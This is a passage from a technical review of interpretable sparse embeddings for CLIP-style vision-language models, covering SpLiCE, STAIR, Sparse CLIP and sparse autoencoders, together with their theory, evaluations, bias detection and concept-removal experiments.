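Negative weights would give SpLiCE more combinations to choose from, so it could match the image's embedding more closely. Bhalla and colleagues exclude them because people would not know how to interpret them. In CLIP's space, a weight of −0.4 for "dog" would not mean that the picture has no dog, although that is the obvious reading.

A negative weight on "dog" adds a vector that points directly away from "dog", with a cosine similarity of −1. That direction probably doesn't represent the absence of dogs, because CLIP tends to place a word and its negation close together. Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every entry in their vocabulary and found that the average similarity to the original entry was 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after it. COCO images are less similar than that to their own captions.

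For 71 pairs of antonyms, the average similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Centred antonyms are therefore nearly unrelated, and subtracting one does not produce the other.

CLIP's training data does little to make the model sensitive to "not". *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M contain a negation. Even in those captions, the other words are usually enough to identify the matching image.

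In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP models an image and four descriptions to choose from. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer said what was in the image, but only 3% of the time when the right answer said what was absent. The second score is below the 25% expected from random guessing because CLIP tends to pick the description that names something visible. For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" matches better than "This image does not include a cat". Models with up to seven times as many parameters were no better.

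CLIP's text encoder has some information about negation in its hidden layers, but makes little use of it in the finished vector. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these layers, and it distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. When they shifted the hidden layers in the direction the classifier had found, the share of searches whose top image had what the user wanted and lacked what the user had excluded rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by a separate AI model. *Not Just What's There* (2026) also finds that a sentence and its negation have similar finished vectors.

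SpLiCE works only with finished vectors, so adding entries like "no people" to its vocabulary would help little. It can still describe some absences, because English has positive words for them. An image of a beach without people might get some weight on "empty" or "deserted", if CLIP's image encoder responds to the absence of people.

### When a few words are enough

Bhalla and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect short word lists to work. They imagine that every image and every text comes from a hidden list ω of concept strengths, such as 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for beach and 0 for nearly everything else. Another hidden list, ε, covers whatever has no meaning, such as the camera angle of a photograph or the sentence structure of a caption. The main text of the published paper sets out four conditions:

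- **Sparsity:** each image or text contains only a few concepts, so ω has at most α non-zero entries, where α is small.
- **Invariance:** CLIP's vectors depend on ω and not on ε.
- **Linearity:** CLIP's vectors are linear in ω, so the vector for a dog on a beach is a weighted sum of the vectors for the dog and the beach.
- **Alignment:** an image and a text with the same ω have the same vector.

The proof is short. By invariance, the vector for our photograph depends only on the two concept strengths. By linearity, it equals 0.8 times the image vector for a pure dog concept plus 0.6 times the image vector for a pure beach concept. By alignment, we can replace those two image vectors with the corresponding text vectors. In general, with f for the image encoder and c_i for the vector of concept i,

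f(image) = Σ_i ω_i c_i(image) = Σ_i ω_i c_i(text).

Sparsity means that at most α terms of the sum are non-zero. These terms are concept vectors, but SpLiCE requires a sum of word vectors. The proof therefore uses a fifth assumption, which appears only in the appendix, that the vector for each concept is the embedding of the word for it. The sum then becomes Cω, with the concept strengths as the weights.

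This assumption matters more for the dispute over fixed vocabularies than the other four do, because it requires the dictionary to have a word for every concept in an image. Qin and colleagues, who want the dimensions to be learned, deny that it does. The proof shows that a word list is enough if there is a word for everything CLIP represents, but it provides no evidence that this condition holds.

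If the photograph contains 0.8 of "dog" and 0.6 of a mood that has no dictionary entry, SpLiCE can leave the mood out. The similarity is then about 0.8, the same as when a high λ removed "beach". Readers can't tell from this score alone whether the missing part had no word in the dictionary or had one that a high λ removed.

SpLiCE can instead approximate the mood with whatever words point in a similar direction. Centring makes the word vectors balance out around zero, so if they span all 512 dimensions, any vector, including a meaningless one, can be reproduced exactly by a positive combination of at most 512 of them. An accurate reconstruction is therefore evidence for the theory only if the list is short and the words fit the picture.

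Some of the other conditions also look doubtful. Bhalla and colleagues name camera orientation as something CLIP should ignore, yet the words they obtained for the average image include "angle view" and, when they left the vocabulary uncentred, "closeup". The word "crane" has one embedding for two concepts, which the fifth assumption does not allow. These problems don't refute SpLiCE, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The method can still work well if they hold only roughly, and how closely they need to hold is an empirical question.

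### Do CLIP's vectors add up?

Researchers have tested the linearity condition most. Bhalla and colleagues combined pairs of images, computed CLIP vectors for each combination and for each image alone, and looked for the weights that best rebuild the combined vector from the separate ones. Both weights were near 0.5, so the combined vector is roughly an average of the other two. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt vector and the real one was about 0.76.

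That is much better than chance in a space with 512 dimensions, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The squared cosine similarity between a vector and its reconstruction is the share of the vector's squared length that the reconstruction captures. Here that share is 0.76² ≈ 0.58, so about 42% of the squared length comes from neither image. It could come from the way the images were combined, from relations between their contents, or from features of CLIP that have no meaning, and this test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

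It also lacks a comparison with other models. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) provide one for a very similar test in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They pasted objects from COCO photographs onto unrelated backgrounds 300,000 times and compared each composite's vector with the plain sum of the object's and background's vectors.

| Model | How it was trained | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
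| SigLIP 2 | Images with texts, using a different loss from CLIP's | 0.90–0.91 |
| CLIP | Images with texts | 0.79–0.82 |
| ImageNet classifiers | Images with category labels | 0.63–0.75 |
| MAE | Images only | 0.71–0.73 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.64–0.66 |

CLIP's vectors add up better than those of models trained without text, but not by much. A similarity of 0.76 would be only slightly above that of the best ImageNet classifier in this test, so by itself it is weak evidence that CLIP has a special structure built from words. The SigLIP 2 result is stronger evidence, with about 18% of the squared length unexplained.

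Text vectors add up even better. Zaazou and Thomas embedded 5,000 pairs of words, such as "bird" and "swamp", separately and together. For CLIP, the sum of the separate vectors had an average similarity of 0.87 to 0.91 with the joint vector, compared with 0.79 for BERT. Some of this similarity comes from the narrow cone, since the two separate prompts already had a similarity of 0.61 to 0.70 with each other. But BERT's separate prompts were about as similar, at 0.66, so the cone cannot account for CLIP's lead.

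Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, come closer to what SpLiCE assumes. They used computer-generated two-object scenes and estimated a vector for each object by averaging the image vectors of all the scenes that contain it. Sums of these object vectors explained 75% of the variation among CLIP's image vectors, or 84% when each object had a separate vector for each position. For an untrained network, the figures were 47% and 53%.

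They then built the scenes from smaller parts, using separate concepts such as a colour and a shape, which is more like building them from words. This explained 71% of the variation when each concept had a different vector for each position, but only 30% when each concept had a single vector. The lower figure seems more relevant to SpLiCE, which uses the same vector for a word wherever the thing is in the picture. But these scenes were designed to vary in only a few ways, and position probably accounts for much less of the variation among ordinary photographs.

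Uselis and colleagues also subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's image vectors. A classifier's accuracy at identifying individual concepts then fell from 94% to 5%, but its accuracy at identifying whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. The remaining vectors therefore contained information about which colour went with which shape, which a sum of separate words would leave out.

All these tests rebuild images from images or texts from texts, while SpLiCE has to rebuild images from texts. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) includes an experiment that crosses between the two in the opposite direction. The researchers embedded a phrase for each object in a scene, such as "large red rubber sphere", and used the average of these vectors to search for the image. The right image was among the top ten for 9.4% of the queries, compared with 23.0%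 for ordinary CLIP, even though the single phrases worked almost perfectly for finding individual properties. Scenes made of simple shapes are easy to confuse, so the loss may well be smaller for everyday photographs.

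## What named dimensions let people see and change

STAIR and SpLiCE attach a word to every dimension so that people can read an embedding, notice anything that looks wrong, and correct it. The evidence that this works is encouraging, but most of the tests are small, and some use different scoring for the word-based method and the method it is compared with.

### Does the right word come first?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the highest-weighted word names what is in the picture. A model had to choose among all 30,522 word pieces in STAIR's vocabulary instead of ImageNet's 1,000 category names. For STAIR, the word pieces are ranked by their weights in the image's embedding. For CLIP, they embedded each word piece as a text and ranked the pieces by their similarity to the image. The table gives the percentage of images whose true label ranked high enough.

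| Test | Model | First | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | STAIR | 32.9 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| | CLIP | 13.7 | 34.3 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | STAIR | 10.3 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| | CLIP | 8.0 | 28.9 | 50.5 |
| Caltech-101 (101 categories) | STAIR | 29.3 | 45.4 | 64.8 |
| | CLIP | 8.1 | 24.2 | 43.8 |

Many labels consist of several word pieces, and the label takes the highest score among them. Suppose the pieces of "German Shepherd Dog" have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 (invented numbers). The label scores 1.4 and ranks first if no other piece in the vocabulary scores higher. The image then counts as correctly read because "dog" is at the top of the list, even though nothing there identifies the breed. Both models are scored this way, so the rule doesn't obviously favour STAIR, but it makes both look more specific than they are. The test can also be too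 strict, since it counts an error when "bird" outranks "gull" for a photograph of a gull, although no reader would be misled.

The test is also harder on CLIP than on STAIR, because CLIP learned from whole captions and many of the pieces in the list are fragments, such as "##ll", that mean little alone. CLIP's 13.7% therefore measures how well this particular list describes its embeddings, and a better list might give a higher figure. Still, having a dimension for every word does not guarantee STAIR's score, since the version of STAIR trained in a single stage scored close to zero.

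Every correct answer in the test is a category name, so the results cover only concepts that have words, and mostly objects. They don't show whether the weight for "stillness" tracks how still a scene is, or whether the embeddings capture relations between things.

### What people make of the words

Bhalla and colleagues asked people to compare SpLiCE's descriptions with those from LF-CBM and IP-OMP, two methods that predict a category from scores for named concepts. For each of twenty random ImageNet images that had been classified correctly, participants saw the six most important concepts from each method, two methods at a time. They rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness. Participants significantly preferred SpLiCE for relevance to the image and for informativeness.

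Bhalla and colleagues do not give the number of participants, which makes the strength of the result hard to judge. All three methods explain images in words, so the study cannot show whether people find words more useful than learned features. Every image had been classified correctly, so the study also did not test whether the words would help anyone notice a mistake.

*Clarity* (2026) reports a study closer to this practical use. Participants saw only the concepts behind a classifier's decision, coloured by whether they supported or opposed it, and had to judge whether the decision was correct. Some classifiers produced a mixture of supporting and opposing concepts that made their decisions look arbitrary. Longer lists can also be mostly wrong. For one photograph of shrubland, human annotators had marked 13 concepts as present. One method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, while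 another selected 54, 11 of them correct.

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, used a study design that would suit SpLiCE well. Participants saw a mix of three words from each of two methods and selected all the words that fit the image. Both methods learn their dimensions first and name them afterwards. One was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an embedding from a few active features out of many. The other was their own method, which rotates the embedding without adding dimensions. Participants accepted more words from the rotation method. The study did not include SpLiCE, so there is still no direct comparison of this kind between fixed and learned dimensions.

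In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) compared concept weights with human judgements on ConVisBench, which contains 610 pairs of videos. Annotators had rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity in main action, main subjects, main objects, location and order of actions. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation multiplied by 100, so a method that ranked the pairs exactly as people did would score 100. On average, the weights from GRACE, their method for learning a shared word-based decomposition, scored 56.3, compared with 50.9 for SpLiCE's weights and 51.7 for the original dense model, Perception-Encoder.

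These scores come from two different procedures. For the dense model, Peirone and colleagues compared each video with the *caption* of the other video and averaged the two similarities. For the concept weights, they compared the two videos directly. They also put the vectors rebuilt from concepts through the caption procedure, and both concept methods then did worse than the dense model:

| Method | Compared with | Objects | Location | Order of actions | Average of all five |
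|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-Encoder | Other video's caption | 57.5 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| SpLiCE, rebuilt vector | Other video's caption | 53.0 | 31.9 | 47.0 | 44.7 |
| GRACE, rebuilt vector | Other video's caption | 44.3 | 32.0 | 40.3 | 41.5 |
| SpLiCE, weights | Other video | 62.1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| GRACE, weights | Other video | 58.6 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| DINOv2 (trained without text) | Other video | 37.4 | 57.4 | 34.6 | 40.7 |

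About half of GRACE's lead over the dense model comes from location. DINOv2, which uses no words, outperforms GRACE on location when it compares videos directly. Short captions probably often omit where a video takes place, so some of GRACE's advantage may come from avoiding captions rather than from using concepts. Comparing pairs of dense Perception-Encoder vectors directly would help settle this, but Peirone and colleagues do not report that comparison.

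The scores for order of actions should also be read with caution, because a good correlation on one aspect does not show that the weights represent that aspect. GRACE gives one list of weights for a whole clip, with no information about what happened first, yet its correlation with human ratings of order is 51.6, presumably because videos that contain the same actions often contain them in the same order. SpLiCE does best on objects, where it beats both GRACE and the dense model. This fits its tendency to select nouns.

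### Finding problems in data and models

Named dimensions also let people summarise a whole dataset by decomposing every image and adding up the weights. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the "man" and "woman" categories of CIFAR-100. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for women, while the only clothing words in the top fifty for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed.

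Because the dimensions are words, the researchers could read them to see where to look. They didn't have to suspect a problem with swimwear beforehand, label any images or train a classifier.

Bhalla and colleagues still had to look at the pictures, because the summaries don't show whether a surprising word comes from the images or from CLIP. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's "kimono" category, although every picture showed a real person. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. By contrast, "lilac flowers" ranked high for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the butterfly pictures they checked did have purple flowers.

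A dataset of car photographs allowed a more systematic check because the true numbers were known. Bhalla and colleagues tracked the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" across cars from 1991 to 2012. The weights generally rose and fell with the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars. Because the weights have no meaningful unit, they can show that yellow cars became more common but not how common they were.

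STAIR's weights led to a similar discovery about its training data. Chen and colleagues noticed that the model gave weight to "https" for many images, which they attributed mainly to text collected from the web, where "https" often appeared alongside pictures. Two other words in their sample results probably have the same origin. "Flick", perhaps a piece of "Flickr", is among the top twenty words for four of the nine images, including a wedding cake and a herd of sheep, and "republished" is among the top twenty for three. In a dense vector, a pattern like this would be spread over many unlabelled numbers and much harder to spot.

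Other researchers have since applied SpLiCE to embeddings of geographic locations (*What's in an Earth Embedding?*, 2026). *From What to How* (2025) looks for such problems using learned components instead of fixed words. It breaks CLIP's embeddings into these components with sparse autoencoders, and found that a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, relied on red backgrounds. The method also estimates how much each component contributes to a prediction, which SpLiCE's list of words does not do by itself. The list can show that "swimwear" helps describe an image, but not that a classifier uses swimwear to recognise women.

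An explanation can also describe a slightly different model from the one in use. When a concept-based version of CLIP picks a different category from CLIP itself, the concepts explain a prediction that CLIP did not make. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the two models picked the same category for 93% of images in a 100-category version of ImageNet, but for only 72% with all 1,000 categories.

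### Removing a concept

If a word controls its concept, setting its weight to zero should remove the concept and leave everything else unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed the weight on "glasses" or "eyewear" and rebuilt the embeddings. They then measured how well zero-shot classification and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the SpLiCE representation, could still detect glasses and gender.

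| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The edit was fairly specific to glasses, since gender accuracy fell much less than glasses accuracy in both tests, but it was incomplete. If half of the test photographs showed glasses, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the glasses accuracy of 0.69 would mean that a fair amount of information about glasses remained.

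This is probably because other words carry some of the same information. Suppose "glasses" has the vector (1, 0), "optician" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and SpLiCE describes a photograph with a weight of 0.5 on each. The rebuilt vector is (0.8, 0.4), and its cosine similarity with "glasses" is 0.89. Deleting "glasses" leaves only "optician", which has a similarity of 0.6 with "glasses". A zero-shot classifier could easily still label the photograph correctly.

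SpLiCE's vocabulary contains many such overlaps. Bhalla and colleagues removed entries only when their similarity exceeded 0.9, so near-synonyms below that threshold remained. Peirone and colleagues sorted a vocabulary of the same size, also taken from LAION captions, into 120 groups of related entries. Half the groups had more than about 110 entries, and one included "staring", "gazing", "observing" and "admiring". Deleting one of these words would leave the others available.

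This overlap limits what editing can guarantee. For example, deleting "old" and "young" does not ensure that a classifier will ignore a person's age.

Spreading a concept over several words also has advantages. When Peirone and colleagues deleted the top concept from descriptions of video pairs, the similarity between the videos dropped significantly with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They see this as a strength of GRACE because one wrongly chosen word does less damage, but it would be a drawback for somebody trying to remove a concept.

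Bhalla and colleagues' second editing test deals with a known flaw in classifiers trained on Waterbirds. Landbirds in this dataset usually appear against land, so classifiers learn to use the background and often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. The researchers deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy for waterbirds on land, the worst-performing group, rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. This is a useful gain from a simple edit, but the classifier still got 40% of waterbirds on land wrong. Some information about the background probably remained under other words.

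A single concept's score can hide how entangled the concept is with others, so *CHOQOLATE* (2026) displays clusters of correlated concepts as word clouds. Its method can then remove concepts without retraining CLIP.

Another is to change the vector itself until the concept is no longer detectable. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared SpLiCE-style deletion with two such methods. The paper's own method puts the vector at right angles to the deleted concept, so in the example above its similarity with "glasses" would be exactly zero. The other, LEACE, uses examples labelled for whether the concept is present to edit the vector so that no linear classifier, which decides from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can detect the concept. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from deleting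 a word, but it does not cover more complex classifiers, and it depends on the labelled examples being representative.

Canizales and colleagues also looked for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction. For some pictures of ships, the set was "bay" and "countryside", so removing only one of them would not have changed the prediction. Tests that delete one concept at a time would miss cases like this and make both concepts look irrelevant when they are not.

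Canizales and colleagues also found a more basic problem with SpLiCE when they applied it to two older image classifiers, whose embeddings they had translated into CLIP's space. Rewriting an embedding in words often changed the prediction even when no concept was deleted, so they dropped SpLiCE from those experiments. The translation and the small vocabulary of 200 concepts may have contributed, so the problem may not occur with CLIP's own embeddings. Still, it shows why an edited embedding should be compared with the unedited rewrite as well as the original. On CelebA, for instance, rewriting alone lowered zero-shot accuracy for glasses from 0.91 to 0.88.

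Researchers can make similar edits without a fixed vocabulary. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, broke CLIP's embeddings into 50 learned directions and removed the ones associated with backgrounds. On Waterbirds, zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. This gain is larger than SpLiCE's, but the starting accuracy was lower and the classifier was different, so the comparison does not show that learned directions are better for editing. On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy by less than one point. Zhao and colleagues still needed language to choose what to remove, since they identified the background directions by comparing them with text descriptions.

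## The case that a fixed vocabulary is too narrow, and for learning the dimensions instead

The edits described so far all removed something the vocabulary has a word for, such as glasses or forests. The main objection to vocabulary-defined embeddings concerns things it has no word for. If every dimension has to stand for a word, the encoders may be unable to learn some of what they could otherwise learn from their training data.

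### Where the claim comes from

The objection goes back to the 2023 STAIR paper. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues list the advantages of searching by words, such as queries with logical operators and lists of forbidden words, but add that STAIR is "not able to capture high-level semantics". They give no example or measurement, and suggest combining the words with dense embeddings in future work.

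In January 2026, Qin and colleagues made a stronger version of the claim in one sentence of their review of related research. They credit STAIR with readable features that work for both images and text. But they blame its predefined space for the missing semantics, and say this keeps the model from making full use of "the richness of the training data".

Neither paper tests the claim. Qin and colleagues compare their model, Sparse CLIP, with dense CLIP models and sparse autoencoders, but not with STAIR. A fair test would be to train both designs on the same data with the same number of dimensions, then score them on relations, themes and moods as well as objects.

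STAIR's published examples are evidence against the broadest form of the claim, that a fixed vocabulary can't capture high-level semantics at all. A photograph of a couple cutting a cake has a weight of 1.47 for "wedding" and 1.0 for "marriage", a table set for dinner has 1.72 for "thanksgiving", and a pair of waterfowl has 1.08 for "courtship". Martinez Pandiani and Presutti's scheme puts events at the top level of meaning, so STAIR does capture some high-level semantics. However, these are selected photographs, and a tiered cake may be enough to predict "wedding".

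### The argument in its strongest form

Neither paper sets out an argument, but their remarks suggest a reasonable one:

1. The training data contain regularities that help to match images with captions but that no entry on the word list names.
2. A dimension that has to keep the meaning of its word cannot also represent one of these regularities.
3. A model that has only such dimensions therefore loses some capacity, because it must ignore these regularities or spend several words on each.

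How much capacity is lost depends on how well a few words can stand in for a missing one.

The version of STAIR that Chen and colleagues trained in a single stage, with nothing to keep the words meaningful, is good evidence for premise 2. It used "eminent" and "nottingham" for teddy bears and "clue" for skiing, so a high weight on "nottingham" doesn't mean that an image has anything to do with Nottingham. They compare this model to a clustering algorithm that reuses words as labels for its clusters.

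The same model's results weaken the conclusion, though. It could use its 30,522 dimensions for anything, yet it barely beat the readable STAIR, scoring 63.7% against 63.4% on CIFAR-100 and 66.7% against 66.6% at finding Flickr30K images by caption. If keeping the words meaningful wasted a lot of capacity, we would expect a larger difference. But the readable model trained for twice as long, which may have narrowed the gap, and these tests mostly involve objects and plain scenes.

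The four kinds of meaning beyond the vocabulary support the argument to different degrees.

**Missing names.** A duck species missing from the list supports premise 1 only until somebody adds it. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that when the list is too small, its method has to choose a more generic concept or combine several less relevant ones. To avoid this, it uses a list of more than 1.3 million concepts. That is practical for describing a finished model, but an encoder like STAIR would need an output for every entry.

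Canizales and colleagues propose checking whether a list is long enough by deleting all of its concepts at once and counting how many of the model's predictions change. If many predictions stay the same, the model must be relying on something that the list does not cover. The test does not show whether the list left out existing words or the missing concepts have no names.

An ordinary word list has no entry for a relation such as "a dog chases a man", so relations fit premise 1 in a sense. But learned dimensions would not solve the problem in general. With 1,000 nouns and 100 relations, there are 100 million possible combinations of a subject, a relation and an object, far more than Sparse CLIP's 55,296 dimensions. It could learn a few common combinations, but it would still represent the rest as a flat list of active features, which does not record who did what to whom.

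**Themes and moods** mostly have names, so they do not support premise 1. If the "stillness" dimension doesn't respond to stillness, one likely reason is that caption writers seldom mention how still a scene is, and a model with learned dimensions would learn from the same captions.

**Regularities without words** support premise 1 directly, because adding words to the list would not capture them. They make the strongest case for the argument but are also the hardest to find evidence for, since a researcher has to describe a regularity in words to present it.

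### How Sparse CLIP learns its dimensions

Qin and colleagues first tried adding parts of a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's training, then found that two simpler changes were enough. They made the final layer of the encoders much wider and, as in STAIR, put a ReLU after it so that no entry is negative. The model learns its dimensions through CLIP's usual contrastive loss, without a word list.

The ReLU makes the vectors sparse because it stops dimensions from cancelling. In an ordinary CLIP model, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of zero because the products 1 and −1 sum to zero, even though both vectors use both dimensions. Without negative numbers, two vectors can have a similarity of zero only if they share no active dimension. Training pushes mismatched images and captions towards low similarity, so the encoders learn to switch off the dimensions the two would otherwise share.

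This uses up dimensions quickly, which is probably why the extra width matters. In small trial runs on 15 million image-text pairs, adding a ReLU at CLIP's normal width lowered ImageNet accuracy. With the ReLU in place, accuracy rose as the vectors became wider, while the number of active dimensions levelled off. Widening the vectors without a ReLU brought no such gain, and every dimension stayed active.

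Qin and colleagues also tried two more direct ways to make the vectors sparse: a penalty on total activation and a rule that keeps only the 512 largest values. Both removed most of the activity at the start of training and led to clearly lower accuracy. With the ReLU, sparsity developed gradually, which they think left the model more room to learn.

For the full-size model, Qin and colleagues widened the vectors from 768 numbers to 55,296. This factor of 72 was the most that would fit on graphics processors with 80 GB of memory. After about six passes over 2.2 billion image-text pairs, the model roughly matched a dense CLIP at classification but did worse at retrieval. The wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and they leave open whether the model's gains come from sparsity or the extra parameters.

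### Controlling sparsity with the logit scale

Qin and colleagues controlled how sparse the vectors became by capping CLIP's learned scaling factor, the logit scale. They lowered the cap from 100 to 50 in one model and to 40 in another. An ImageNet photograph activated 469 dimensions on average in the first model and 344 in the second. In the small runs, a cap of 20 lowered accuracy substantially.

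They say that they have no complete theoretical explanation for this effect, but simple arithmetic suggests part of one. Suppose a caption competes with 32,767 others that all have the same lower similarity to the image. To get a probability of 50%, its score must be higher than theirs by ln 32,767, or about 10.4. The required difference in cosine similarity is 10.4 divided by the scaling factor:

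| Cap on the scaling factor | Required difference in cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.52 |

A lower cap therefore forces the encoders to separate matching and mismatched pairs more widely. Similarities cannot fall below zero in Sparse CLIP, so one way to widen the gap is for mismatched pairs to share fewer active dimensions. At a cap of 20, the required gap may be too large for many pairs, since a photograph often fits several captions fairly well.

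### The link to non-negative matrix factorisation

The theory behind Sparse CLIP comes from Wang and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that a form of contrastive learning without negative numbers is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation. This older technique approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. In this case, the large table has a row for every image v and a column for every caption l, and its entries are

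A(v, l) = P(v, l) / √(P(v) P(l)),

where P(v, l) is the probability of drawing v and l as a matching pair, and P(v) and P(l) are the probabilities of drawing each separately. The aim is to find non-negative vectors f(v) and g(l) such that √(P(v) P(l)) f(v) · g(l) is as close as possible to A(v, l). The squared error for one entry is

P(v, l)² / (P(v) P(l)) − 2 P(v, l) f(v) · g(l) + P(v) P(l) (f(v) · g(l))².

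The first term does not depend on the vectors. Summed over the whole table, the second term is −2 times the average similarity of matching pairs, and the third is the average squared similarity of random pairs. Reducing the total error therefore makes matching pairs similar and random pairs dissimilar, as contrastive learning does.

Suppose each of two gull photographs fits either of two gull captions equally well, and the same holds for two dog photographs and two dog captions. Then A is 0.5 for every pair about the same animal and 0 for every other pair. Two dimensions reproduce this table exactly if, after scaling, every gull item has the vector (0.71, 0) and every dog item has (0, 0.71). Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees would preserve their dot products, but it would turn (0, 0.71) into (−0.5, 0.5), and the ReLU rules out negative entries.

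Each dimension thus stands for a group of images and captions that occur together. The calculation never uses the words "gull" and "dog", and would find the same groups if neither animal had a name. This shows how training could learn a dimension for a pattern that has no name, but it doesn't show that web data contain many such patterns.

The proof also relies on conditions that Sparse CLIP meets only roughly. It covers a simpler loss based on squares, whereas Sparse CLIP uses CLIP's logarithmic loss. It assumes that an image and its caption are related only through the hidden group they belong to. The solution is unique only if every group has at least one example that belongs to no other group.

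Wang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a simple case. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and treated any two images of the same category as a match. Nearly all the activity was in ten dimensions.

### What the learned dimensions respond to

Qin and colleagues examined individual dimensions by finding the words and images that activate them most. A dimension labelled "British" responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and its strongest words are mainly city names. They found the same pattern in many dimensions for places. Another dimension responds only to the footballer David Beckham. The "dog" and "cat" dimensions respond to photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text.

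The "British" dimension is a good example of high-level meaning, because banknotes and food have little in common visually. But "British" is an ordinary word that a fixed vocabulary could include. STAIR similarly gives "scotland" a weight of 1.09 and "cumbria" 1.32 for a photograph of sheep on a road. Beckham's name might well be missing from a general vocabulary, but somebody could add it.

Qin and colleagues also looked at the same dimensions at five points during training, from 1% of the way through to the end. Most of them responded to both images and text from the beginning, but what they responded to often changed:

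| Final meaning | Earlier stages |
|---|---|
| British | British-style houses |
| David Beckham | Beards and goatees, then the actor Ryan Gosling |
| Lionel Messi | Various sports pictures, then football in general |
| Dog rose | Red fruits and random creatures, then rose hips |
| Conjunctivitis | Eye make-up |

When the Beckham dimension stopped responding to Gosling, another dimension began responding to him. A fixed vocabulary prevents this kind of reassignment, so these histories illustrate premise 2 well. It is less clear whether the freedom to reassign is useful. Qin and colleagues say they do not know whether the changes reflect growing knowledge or noise, and they chose the examples for being striking.

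The conjunctivitis dimension is the closest example of a visual pattern that has no word. At the end of training, its strongest word is "conjunctivitis", but it still responds to some pictures of eye make-up. This could be a visual category of coloured or reddened eyes, which no common English word covers. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not reliably distinguish make-up from inflammation. Both explanations fit the evidence, but a doctor would want separate dimensions for make-up and inflammation.

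### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Sparse CLIP has to be trained from scratch. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns its dimensions, but it works on a finished CLIP model. Its single hidden layer, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), is between two and more than a hundred times as wide as the original vector. In the basic version,

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

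Here x is CLIP's vector, z holds the strengths of the features, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

This is almost the same trade-off as in SpLiCE, except that an SAE learns the directions it builds the vector from (the columns of W_dec) instead of taking them from a word list. Once trained, it also computes the feature strengths in a single step, without solving a new optimization problem for each image.

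These features can be much more coherent than the individual numbers inside CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each feature by how similar the images that activate it are, according to DINOv2, a model trained without text. In CLIP's final layer, the best original number scored 0.01, while the best feature of an equally wide SAE scored 0.57. When 71 participants judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. Neither training the SAE nor computing the score involved words, so coherent visual features evidently do not require a vocabulary. But the best examples were things like koalas and hockey, which any word list could include.

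The number of active features is a difficult choice in an ordinary SAE. The penalty in the formula makes all the strengths too small, as it does in SpLiCE. Many SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, but a plain picture may need fewer than a busy one. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid choosing a single number. During training, their SAE rebuilds each vector several times, first from its 64 strongest features, then from 128, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss adds up the errors:

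L = Σ_i α_i ‖x − x̂_i‖²,

where x̂_i is the reconstruction at level i and α_i is the importance of that level. The strongest features have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, which encourages them to capture broad concepts, while the later ones add detail.

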